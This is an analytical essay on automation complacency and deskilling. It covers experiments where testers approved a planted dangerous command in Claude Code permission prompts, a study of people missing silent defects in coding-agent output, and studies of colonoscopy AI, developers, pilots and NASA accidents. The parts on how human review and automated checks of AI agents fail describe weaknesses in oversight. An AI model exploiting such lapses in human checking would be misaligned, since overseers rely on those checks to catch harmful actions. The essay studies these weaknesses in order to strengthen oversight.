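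The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that later experiments found the same complacency in experts. It is less clear how the result applies to machines that rarely fail. Missing one fault in eight is poor by aviation standards, and Parasuraman and colleagues only suspected that complacency would also matter at 99% reliability or more. A coding agent's reliability varies with the task, but the agent writes just as fluently when it is wrong, so its user may experience its reliability as constant.

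### One dangerous command

In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to use Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, regardless of the tester's choice. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for.

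Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline looks like habituation, but about 83% of testers approved the command even early on, before habituation could have had much effect. After fifty more prompts, the approval rate was another 12 percentage points higher. The testers may already have been in the habit of clicking "yes" on cookie notices and software installers, or they may never have thought of the prompts as something to read.

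The decline is also less certain than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment compares different people at different points and doesn't show any individual getting worse. The comparison could still measure a decline if the organisers had chosen the command's position at random for each tester and every tester had reached it, but Anthropic says only that the command came "partway through".

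The published refusal rates, 17% for testers who met the command early and 5% for those who met it after 50 prompts, could arise without any tester becoming less attentive. Suppose careful testers refuse the command 25% of the time and hurried testers 5%, and neither kind changes during the session. Careful testers read slowly, so they rarely get through 50 prompts before the session ends. If 60% of the testers who met the command early were careful, that group would refuse it 17% of the time. If everyone who met it after 50 prompts was hurried, that group would refuse it 5% of the time.

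The late group can't have been large either. If refusals fell steadily over the session, the average of 13.6% implies that at most about 28% of testers, or about 300 people, met the command after 50 prompts. About 15 of them refused. The gap between 17% and 5% is still too wide to be luck, but these figures don't show whether the decline would continue or where it would level off.

The artificial setting could have pushed the overall result in either direction. People usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. But these testers were not working on their own code, and deleting a folder does no harm in an environment that exists only for a study, so a tester could have understood the command and approved it anyway. It is also unclear how much the testers knew about such commands. The text of the post calls them "professional testers", while Anthropic's chart caption calls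 them "paid developers".

The company also had an interest in the result, because the same post announced that its automated check would become the default. According to Anthropic, the check blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals are enough to work out how often people and the check agreed:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
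| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Of the 116 commands that the check let through, people refused 6, or about 5%. Putting these testers behind the check would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, the experiment had no group that saw prompts only occasionally. An employer would need that comparison, because someone who sees one prompt a day may read it more carefully than someone who has already seen fifty.

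The 89% figure is hard to judge because the post does not report how often the check would have stopped harmless commands in this study, and a check that refused everything would catch every dangerous command. The choice of commands also matters, since a company that has spent months building a filter for destructive actions knows which ones the filter catches best. Willison found it easy to believe that people stop reading prompts, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims about deliberate attacks.

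The low human figure is easier to believe than the comparison because it is consistent with how rarely Claude Code users reject prompts in their own work.

### Feeling vigilant and being vigilant

A permission prompt takes seconds to answer, so a person who approves a bad one may not have looked at it. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) did look, and they often missed the fault anyway.

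The researchers began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI. Most said they checked less when the stakes were low or the AI had been doing well. Some had decided to check less, while others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. One had been accepting an AI's answers until it cited an article that did not exist, which the user said "snapped me out of it".

The researchers then gave 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python six short tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it was visibly broken, failing the automatic tests with a comment beside the failed tests that explained why. In the other two, it contained a silent defect, a mistake that the tests didn't catch. Participants had to pass the tests before moving on, but the instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functions.

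In one task, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract any refunds. The silent defect ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants readily identified the visible failures, which a message on the screen pointed out. They found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% for the hardest defect to 75% for the refund defect, so another set of defects could have given a very different average. It also rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 57% for advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than people who rarely did, which is some evidence against the idea that experience with agents teaches people to supervise them.

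After each task, participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the silent defect (79%), they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not.

Participants were almost as confident about the bad code as about the good. This makes sense if their confidence came from plausible code and passing tests, which they saw in both cases. One participant explained that when the tests passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." Their average confidence of around 4 out of 5 seems fair overall, because about 80% of all their tasks ended with working code if they repaired all the visible failures and left the correct code alone.

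Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in checking each silent defect. I grouped their counts by where the checking stopped.

| How the task ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the required tests | 6 |
| The participant checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
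| A check exposed the defect, but the participant misread the result | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| The participant fixed the defect | 28 |

In 37 of the 43 tasks with a missed defect, the person had done more checking than the rules required, but usually the wrong kind. Some asked the agent to check its own work, which left the agent to decide what might be wrong. An instruction to "check carefully" would probably have changed little, because they thought they already had.

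Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a slightly better guide to whether they had caught a defect than their confidence was, but only when comparing the same person's ratings across tasks. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught it. The ratings were of little use for comparing different people, since one person could give a 4 for the same thoroughness that another would rate a 3.

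Time spent on the task was the clearest difference between success and failure. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This gap is partly a result of finding the defect, since some of the extra time went into repairing the code. Successful participants also spent a larger share of the task not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A log of clicks would show these pauses as inactivity. Data from eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch did not reliably predict who was about to miss something.

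These programmers caught 39% of defects that they had to search for, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of commands that were visibly dangerous. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the people and tasks were different. But the programmers had only six decisions to make and several minutes for each, which may matter more than how well hidden the problem is.

### What brings attention back, and for how long

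Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks. The researchers then showed them how their solutions had done, and they fixed 51% in the next three. They went beyond the required tests in about 91% of tasks both before and after this feedback, but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks afterwards, up from 31%. Their confidence hardly changed, so they had become better at finding defects but not at knowing when they had missed one.

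Showing people their mistakes is therefore a promising remedy, although the study can't show that it caused the improvement. Everyone saw their results, so there was no comparison group, and three tasks of practice may also have helped. One participant said the results made them suspect "a trap in the questions". That suspicion is useful in an experiment where a third of the tasks contain a trap, but it may fade over months of ordinary work in which most changes are fine. The study tracked the improvement for only three short tasks.

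A visible failure seems to help for an even shorter time. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task that had visibly failed, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure briefly made people more careful and that a single success undid this effect.

That explanation doesn't fully fit the numbers. Participants whose silent defect came before the visible failure in the same round fixed it 39% of the time. If the extra care had merely worn off, the rate should have fallen back to about 39%, not to 9%. One correct task may have made people less careful than they were at the start, but there are more mundane explanations. The 11 cases come from only six people, for whom the silent defect was always the last task of the round, and one more success would double their rate. The counts are also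 slightly inconsistent. The 12 and 1 successes add up to 13 of 35, or 37%, but the paper reports 40% for all the silent defects that followed a failure. The researchers call the result suggestive.

The improvement that lasted longest came from varying the machine's reliability. In the 1992 report, people using the varying system still had their advantage after two hours in the simulator. But no employer would want to make a good system worse for this purpose, because more mistakes could get through even if the overseer became more alert. Suppose a system is right 99% of the time and its overseer, who has stopped paying much attention, catches 40% of its mistakes, so 0.6% of cases go wrong. If the employer made the system alternate evenly between 99% and 90%, and the overseer became alert enough to catch 80% of its mistakes, 1.1% of cases would go wrong, nearly twice as many.

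Planted errors could provide the variation without the harm, as long as somebody removes the ones the reviewer misses. Mitchell and colleagues propose that a missed item should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Each tester in Anthropic's experiment saw only one planted item, so it doesn't show whether catching or missing one makes people more careful afterwards. *Looks Fine to Me* offers closer evidence, because participants learned which planted defects they had missed and then did better.

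Planted defects are also a slow way to measure one person. If a reviewer's catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, an employer needs about 80 planted defects for each measurement to have a good chance of telling the drop from bad luck. If the reviewer checks 20 changes a day and one in ten contains a planted defect, each measurement takes eight weeks. Eight reviewers together would check 80 planted defects in a week, but the result would describe the team and wouldn't show how any one reviewer had changed.

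Another approach is to make people think before they see or accept the machine's answer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having overseers write down their own view first and asking them questions such as what evidence would change their mind. Dissanayake and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and others, who found that such "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce over-reliance on AI. In 34 of the 43 misses in the table of missed defects, the person never ran a check that could have exposed the defect, so asking a code reviewer "Which input would break this code?" seems more useful than asking "Are you sure?". However, people may get used to a question that appears before every approval and learn to type anything that makes it go away. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people dislike systems that make them rely on AI less, so users may switch the questions off if they can.

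Removing the competing work had a large effect in the flight simulator, where people who only had to watch the dials caught faults very efficiently. For a software team, this would mean setting aside time for review instead of fitting it in while an agent runs, which would use up some of the time the agent saved. The simulator also produced a fault every few minutes, and someone watching a system that fails once a month may find it much harder to stay alert.

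Another experiment in the 1992 report gives rotation some support. Parasuraman and colleagues had people do a task by hand for ten minutes, leave it to the automatic system for ten minutes and then take it back. They repeated this four times. People did the task as well after taking it back as before, and they often did the other tasks better while one was automatic, though that benefit shrank with practice. There were only six people for each kind of task, and ten minutes is too short for anyone to lose a skill.

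The experiment also included a rough test of supervision. The automatic system occasionally made small errors, and the researchers told participants to note these and report them at the end of a block. They asked for reports after only some blocks, so that participants would not search for errors. Participants reported half of the errors in steering, 40% on the dials and a quarter in fuel management, the most complicated task. Taking turns with the machine kept participants able to do the work, but they still missed half or more of its errors on each task.

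## What happens when the AI is taken away

In the flight simulator, people did a task as well after ten minutes of automation as they had before it. Someone who uses AI every day for a year has much longer to lose an ability, and her output won't reveal any loss while she is using the tool. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of people who build skills with AI, notes that practice histories and portfolios likewise don't show whether the person was still practising.

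Taking the tool away is therefore the strictest test. It covers willingness as well as ability, since a programmer may be able to write a routine by hand and still refuse to. The test can mislead in the first few days, when people are slow only because they had arranged their work around the tool, so researchers should ideally repeat it months later. The studies that come closest to this test are of doctors.

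### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

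Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021. From then on, the tool was switched on or off by date on a random schedule. The researchers excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies under this schedule and compared unassisted colonoscopies in the three months before the tool arrived with unassisted ones in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

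Before the tool arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it arrived, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) on days without it. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the tool become less motivated and less focused without it. But the tool wasn't the only thing that changed between the two periods they compared. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme. This freed capacity at the centres, which took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had been referred.

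The colonoscopies that doctors did with the tool give some support to this explanation. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 28.4% of those they did before the tool arrived. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a sign that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills it had already weakened. That could be right, but a change in the patients would have lowered detection rates both with and without the tool after it arrived, and would explain the assisted result without any loss of skill.

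The drop also varied a lot between centres. Subtracting the published counts before AI from each centre's total gives the rates afterwards:

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, unassisted | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

The researchers note that Centre 3 may have had an unusually good three months before the tool arrived, in which case its rate would have fallen anyway. Without Centre 3, the overall rate falls from 24.7% to 20.2%, a drop that could be due to chance. But rates fell at all four centres, which a lucky start at one of them can't explain.

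In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) adds that the paper does not make clear how patients came to be in the later group. She also notes that the study has no data on withdrawal time, the time the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. If doctors hurried because they had more patients, they would have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill. The doctors' detection rate was also low by American standards (the target is now 35%), so the result may not carry over to doctors who find more.

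Four months after the study appeared, the same journal printed several letters about it. In one that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have moved their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the examination, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They call this skill reallocation and consider it safe as long as hospitals maintain doctors' unaided ability, for example by scheduling practice with the AI off. The Polish doctors found no more adenomas with the tool than before it arrived, which gives little sign that their attention went somewhere more useful. In a reply, three of the Polish study's researchers describe their work as hypothesis-generating and ask for trials.

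### Norway and Japan

The Polish doctors had the tool on some days and not on others, so the study shows how people work without a tool they expect to get back. In Norway, researchers took it away altogether.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Before the study, seven of the doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies and six had done more. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

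| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Six of the 13 doctors found fewer polyps than before, five found more and two found about the same number, which is roughly what chance would produce. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times their original odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69, so a loss that large looks unlikely in Norway, though a smaller one is possible.

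Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm in Poland may have disappeared after the AI had been gone for a while. Their data fit this idea, since the experienced doctors did their last-phase colonoscopies about four months, on average, after those with AI. A loss that lasted a few weeks would have been hard to see.

But there are other explanations for the difference. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the tool than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their last phase came about 17 months after their first on average, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. And the Norwegian measure leaves out the smallest polyps, which are the ones AI mainly helps to find, so it would not show whether doctors had stopped noticing them.

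According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found that doctors' unassisted detection did not get worse after an AI tool arrived. The study followed doctors at one centre for three years, using more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The study team included developers of the tool. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura adds that the doctors worked both with and without AI throughout, so it is hard to separate the tool's direct effect from anything they learned from it. Okumura also says that studies of deskilling differ too much for firm conclusions.

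Okumura was answering a letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), which points out that doctors in the same study found invasive cancer in 1.8% of colonoscopies without AI and only 0.7% with it. The letter attributes this to the tool drawing attention to trivial growths. Okumura thinks the patients probably differed in ways the matching missed, because the cancers averaged two centimetres across and doctors would hardly need AI to see them. If the letter is right, the detection rate is a poor measure of what doctors may be losing, and the other colonoscopy studies have the same weakness.

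There is even less evidence about people who learn the job with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who had learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than trainees who had learned without it. The study included only six doctors, and any difference in talent between the two groups would look like an effect of the training.

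### Developers who held back their tasks

Software developers have been reluctant to give up AI even for an experiment. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran two studies of how much AI speeds up experienced open-source programmers. In both, developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. In the first study, which used early-2025 tools, tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR believes that developers probably work faster with newer tools, so that result is out of date.

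METR's second study began in August 2025 and included 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. Other developers declined to take part. Some participants were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

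When developers withhold tasks from a study because they don't want to do them without AI, the study underestimates how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI would cut three of them to 2 hours and the other seven to 9 hours, saving 31 of her 100 hours. She withholds the three tasks because she doesn't want to risk spending 10 hours on a 2-hour job, so the researchers see only the other seven and estimate a saving of 10%. If better tools later cut six of the ten tasks to 2 hours, the true saving would rise to 52%. But she would then withhold six tasks, and the estimate would still be 10%.

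In METR's raw estimates, AI cut the time per task by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures a likely lower bound on the gain but only weak evidence of its size. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

The missing tasks are themselves evidence of what developers now expect. One developer compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting "more used to taking an Uber". In the reference-point model, developers refuse to work without AI because they have come to see 2 hours as normal for a task, so 10 hours feels like a loss. However, a developer could also refuse because AI is the better option, without feeling any loss. She may also overestimate how much time AI saves her. In the 2025 study, developers believed that AI had made them faster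 when it had slowed them down.

Lower pay may also have contributed. METR paid developers $150 an hour in the first study and $50 in the second. METR's interviews suggest that expectations mattered more, and a pay cut alone doesn't explain why developers held back the tasks that AI is best at. But it could easily have made them less willing to do those tasks by hand. METR could separate the two causes by offering the old rate to some developers, chosen at random, and seeing how many tasks they still held back.

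Press coverage has overstated developers' refusal to work without AI. METR collected data from 57 people, who did some of their tasks without AI, though The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026) reported that METR could not repeat its study because developers refused to take part. None of the 57 had to give up AI for long, so the study can't show whether their reluctance would fade after a few months without it, as the model predicts.

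### Experiments that remove the help

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of AI from differences between people who choose to use it and people who don't, although most last less than an afternoon. One of the longer ones, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025), took place in a high school. Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, others used a version that offered hints instead of answers, and a third group had no AI. Both AI groups did better during practice. When everyone then took an exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the group that had no AI. They had practised with the chatbot for four 90-minute sessions, according to *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a modelling paper that uses this result.

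Students who practised with the hint version of the AI tutor did about as well in the exam as those who practised without AI. According to *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), this is not evidence that this safer version taught them anything extra. Its benefit during practice had largely disappeared by the exam.

The students were still learning the skill, so they had not lost it. *When AI performs, what remains* (2026), a review of AI's effects on people's abilities, distinguishes *deskilling*, losing an ability through disuse, from *never-skilling*, failing to acquire it. Taking the AI away looks much the same in both cases, but the remedy differs. An engineer with 15 years of experience can return to something she once knew, while a new graduate who has always used agents has to learn it for the first time. Some of the skills he lacks matter directly for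 supervising agents. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling, describes a study in which people with access to an AI assistant were worse at reading and debugging code, especially when they used the assistant passively.

Adults who already have a skill can also do worse immediately after using AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. Some people solved problems with a chatbot that already had the answers, until the researchers removed it without warning. Everyone then had three final problems to do alone, and could skip any without penalty.

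| Experiment | Solved after AI | Solved, no AI at any point | Skipped after AI | Skipped, no AI at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect of losing the chatbot. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and people with the chatbot could pass that test by asking it for answers. Mainly as a result, the group without AI lost 43 of its 163 members and the AI group only 6 of 191, so more of the weak solvers stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before introducing the chatbot. The gap in problems solved was 6 points, down from 17 in the first experiment, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

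Reduced persistence, which Liu and colleagues emphasise, can't explain the whole effect. In each experiment, the gap in skipping was about half the gap in solving, so about half of the gap in solving would remain even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped. People can't have lost the ability to do fractions in a quarter of an hour, but those without AI had just worked through five to twelve similar problems themselves, and that practice probably explains some of the remaining gap.

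How people used the chatbot seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. But people chose how to use it. Those who ignored it solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who never had it, which suggests that the people who ignored it were more able or more determined.

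One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is a shifting reference point, where people get used to a chatbot answering in seconds and a problem that takes two minutes starts to feel long. They tested people only immediately after removing the chatbot, so they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. If a reference point can shift in ten minutes, it may shift back just as quickly. Their participants also had no financial reason to persist, since pay did not depend on correct answers, whereas an employee who gives up on a task usually has to explain why.

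*Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, a 2025 paper by Suqing Wu and colleagues, reports a series of experiments with more than 3,500 people. Participants did a task such as drafting an email, with or without ChatGPT, and then did a different task alone. Using ChatGPT improved their work on the first task but not the second. People who went from working with AI to working alone reported feeling more in control, but also less interested in the second task and more bored. If a manager withdrew an AI tool, workers might therefore complain that their work was dull even though they could still do it well.

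### Italy's month without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there until 28 April. Italian users had not chosen to lose access, and people elsewhere in Europe kept theirs, so the ban is a rare natural experiment in suddenly taking AI away.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub in Italy and other European countries around the time Italy blocked ChatGPT. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered. The use of tools for getting around internet blocks also jumped, so many programmers had probably regained access to ChatGPT rather than returned to their old way of working.

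The size of the drop is also doubtful, because ChatGPT had been available for only four months, a short time to become so dependent on it. In a later version with more than 36,000 users, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, the same economists found that less experienced Italian programmers produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. The results depend on which programmers are counted, and the ban was too short and too easy to evade to show what happens to workers' skills. It does show what an employer might expect after withdrawing a popular tool that staff can still open on their phones.

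### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Bainbridge predicted that an expert who only monitors will slowly become a novice. Airline pilots' records are the best available evidence on this, because pilots have worked with automation for decades. Two simulator studies support part of the prediction.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand, without the usual automatic aids. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few landings a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. How much a pilot had flown recently predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. The study did not follow pilots over time, and airlines don't assign them to fleets at random, so the long-haul pilots could have been worse to begin with, though it's hard to see why.

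Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' aircraft control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation flew did worse at these tasks.

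The two studies' results on hand control differ somewhat. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured small deviations in a large group, while Casner and colleagues graded a small group more broadly, so a skill could be measurably worse in the first study and still good enough in the second. The second finding is more worrying for overseers of AI agents, because most of a reviewer's job is keeping track of what a program is doing and noticing failures. Typing code is the equivalent of handling the controls, and a reviewer can manage without it.

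### Whether lost skill comes back

Doctors, pilots and programmers who have lost some skill can presumably practise again. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls deskilling the most straightforward of AI's harms to fix in principle, because the remedy is to restore the missing practice. That is reasonable, but it is an expectation rather than a measured result.

People can keep part of a skill that a single test would count as lost. The best support for this comes from older research on memory. In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of meaningless syllables and timed himself relearning them later. After a month he could recall little, but relearning took about a fifth less time than learning had. A professional with decades of practice should keep far more than Ebbinghaus did. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative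 AI* (2026) notes that *overlearning*, or practising well beyond first mastery, protects against decay. It also warns that professionals may not notice how much skill they have lost, so they may not know they need to practise.

How quickly skill fades depends on the kind of skill. Arthur and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 53 studies and found that people who had not used a skill for more than a year performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse than at the end of training. Physical skills held up better than mental ones, which matches what Casner and colleagues saw in pilots. But people in most of the 53 studies had only brief training in a new skill, so the results probably overstate how much an experienced engineer would lose in a year.

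*The enrichment paradox* estimates rates of forgetting by fitting one equation to four cases of deskilling, including the Polish doctors and the high-school students. The fitted rates differ by a factor of about 25. Each rate was chosen to match a single observed decline, so the equation was bound to fit. The doctors' rate also assumes that their whole decline was due to forgetting, so it is too high if part of the decline came from a change in patients.

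None of these studies of AI measured relearning directly, by withdrawing the tool and then testing the same people repeatedly to see how fast they returned to baseline. The Norwegian trial comes closest, but it reports one average for all the colonoscopies done after the AI was removed. In that average, a doctor who started badly and recovered within a month would look much the same as one who had lost no skill.

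Measuring recovery would take many patients. If a doctor normally finds adenomas in 28% of colonoscopies, her rate over any 100 of them could range from about 19% to 37% by chance, which would hide a loss and recovery of six percentage points. Researchers would need about 820 colonoscopies in each period to have a good chance of detecting a drop as large as the one in Poland. The Norwegian doctors did 1,521 in their entire last phase, not quite enough for two periods. Programming may be easier to study, because an employer can give the same planted defects to many reviewers in the same week. The employer would need to stop some reviewers from using AI for several months, and METR's experience suggests that it should ask how many would agree before it pays for the defects.

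## Organisations after accidents and rule changes

A doctor can practise to regain lost skill, but an organisation that has relaxed a standard may find it harder to recover, because its staff may have forgotten the old standard or believe the new one is just as safe. An accident can force them to reconsider the standard. NASA, the US space agency, is a well-documented example. It lost two space shuttles 17 years apart and tightened its rules after the first loss.

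### How a tolerated fault became the standard

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past a rubber seal, called an O-ring, in a joint of one of the booster rockets. The Rogers Commission, the official inquiry, concluded in its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* that NASA and the booster's manufacturer had failed to recognise the joint as a problem, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted it as a risk of flying.

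The sociologist Diane Vaughan first suspected that NASA managers had knowingly broken the rules before the Challenger disaster to keep to their schedule. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she found at the National Archives that NASA had consistently followed a clear decision-making procedure. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, Vaughan (2015) called what had happened the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people repeatedly saw evidence that something was wrong and came to accept it as normal.

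When engineers found damage after a flight, they recorded it as a possible danger, studied it and declared the risk acceptable, and NASA launched again. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the inquiry into the second accident, explains why this procedure failed to stop the problem growing. The design allowed no erosion of the O-rings, so the first case broke the specification, but engineers concluded that the joint could tolerate it. From then on they compared new damage with damage they had already accepted, and took similar erosion as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted.

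Small steps can add up to a large change that nobody chose. Suppose a team accepts any fault up to 20% worse than the worst one it has accepted so far. After ten increases of 20%, it is accepting faults about six times as bad as at the start.

The evidence also looked reassuring at the time. A damaged flight might be followed by several with little or no damage, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. In January 1985, after a shuttle had stood on the launch pad through three unusually cold nights, hot gas got past the first O-ring and reached the second. Engineers decided that such cold was unlikely to recur in Florida, and the temperature tests they needed were delayed.

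A year later, the manufacturer's engineers advised against launching below 53°F. The temperature at launch was 36°F. Engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but managers asked them to show that this one was unsafe, and they didn't have the measurements to prove it. NASA had not paid for thorough tests, which might have changed its mind, because it had already classed the erosion as acceptable. A reviewer who stops checking misses evidence in the same way.

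NASA's main evidence that the shuttle was safe was that it had returned from 24 flights. But if every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, there would have been a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. That record could justify relaxing a rule about something cheap to repair, but not a rule that protected seven lives.

### Whether the tightening after 1986 lasted

NASA made many changes after Challenger, and their results varied widely. The table draws on the Board's findings and on Vaughan's chapter *System Effects*, which compares the two accidents.

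| What NASA did after Challenger | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Redesigned the booster joint, which took most of a 32-month halt in flights | The joint did not cause the second accident |
| Moved control of the shuttle programme from Houston to headquarters | NASA moved it back in February 1996 |
| Set up a safety office at headquarters | The office never got the direct authority that the Rogers Commission had recommended |
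| Hired more safety staff | NASA cut safety staff again during the 1990s |
| Recorded all faults so that it could follow trends | In 2003, the Board found no systematic way of spotting trends |
| Promised to treat the shuttle as experimental | NASA planned launches as if it could rely on the dates |

The shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth in 2003, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the wing. The foam had a history much like that of the O-rings. One section of it had come off on about 10% of the flights for which NASA had usable images, and engineers had come to regard the damage as a maintenance problem.

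After Challenger, NASA introduced a safeguard that labelled familiar faults "in-family" so that unfamiliar ones would get more attention. Foam strikes were familiar, so they got less. In October 2002, an unusually large piece of foam hit part of a booster rocket. Managers gave this strike a lower status than earlier ones of its kind and put off the deadline for dealing with it until after Columbia's flight.

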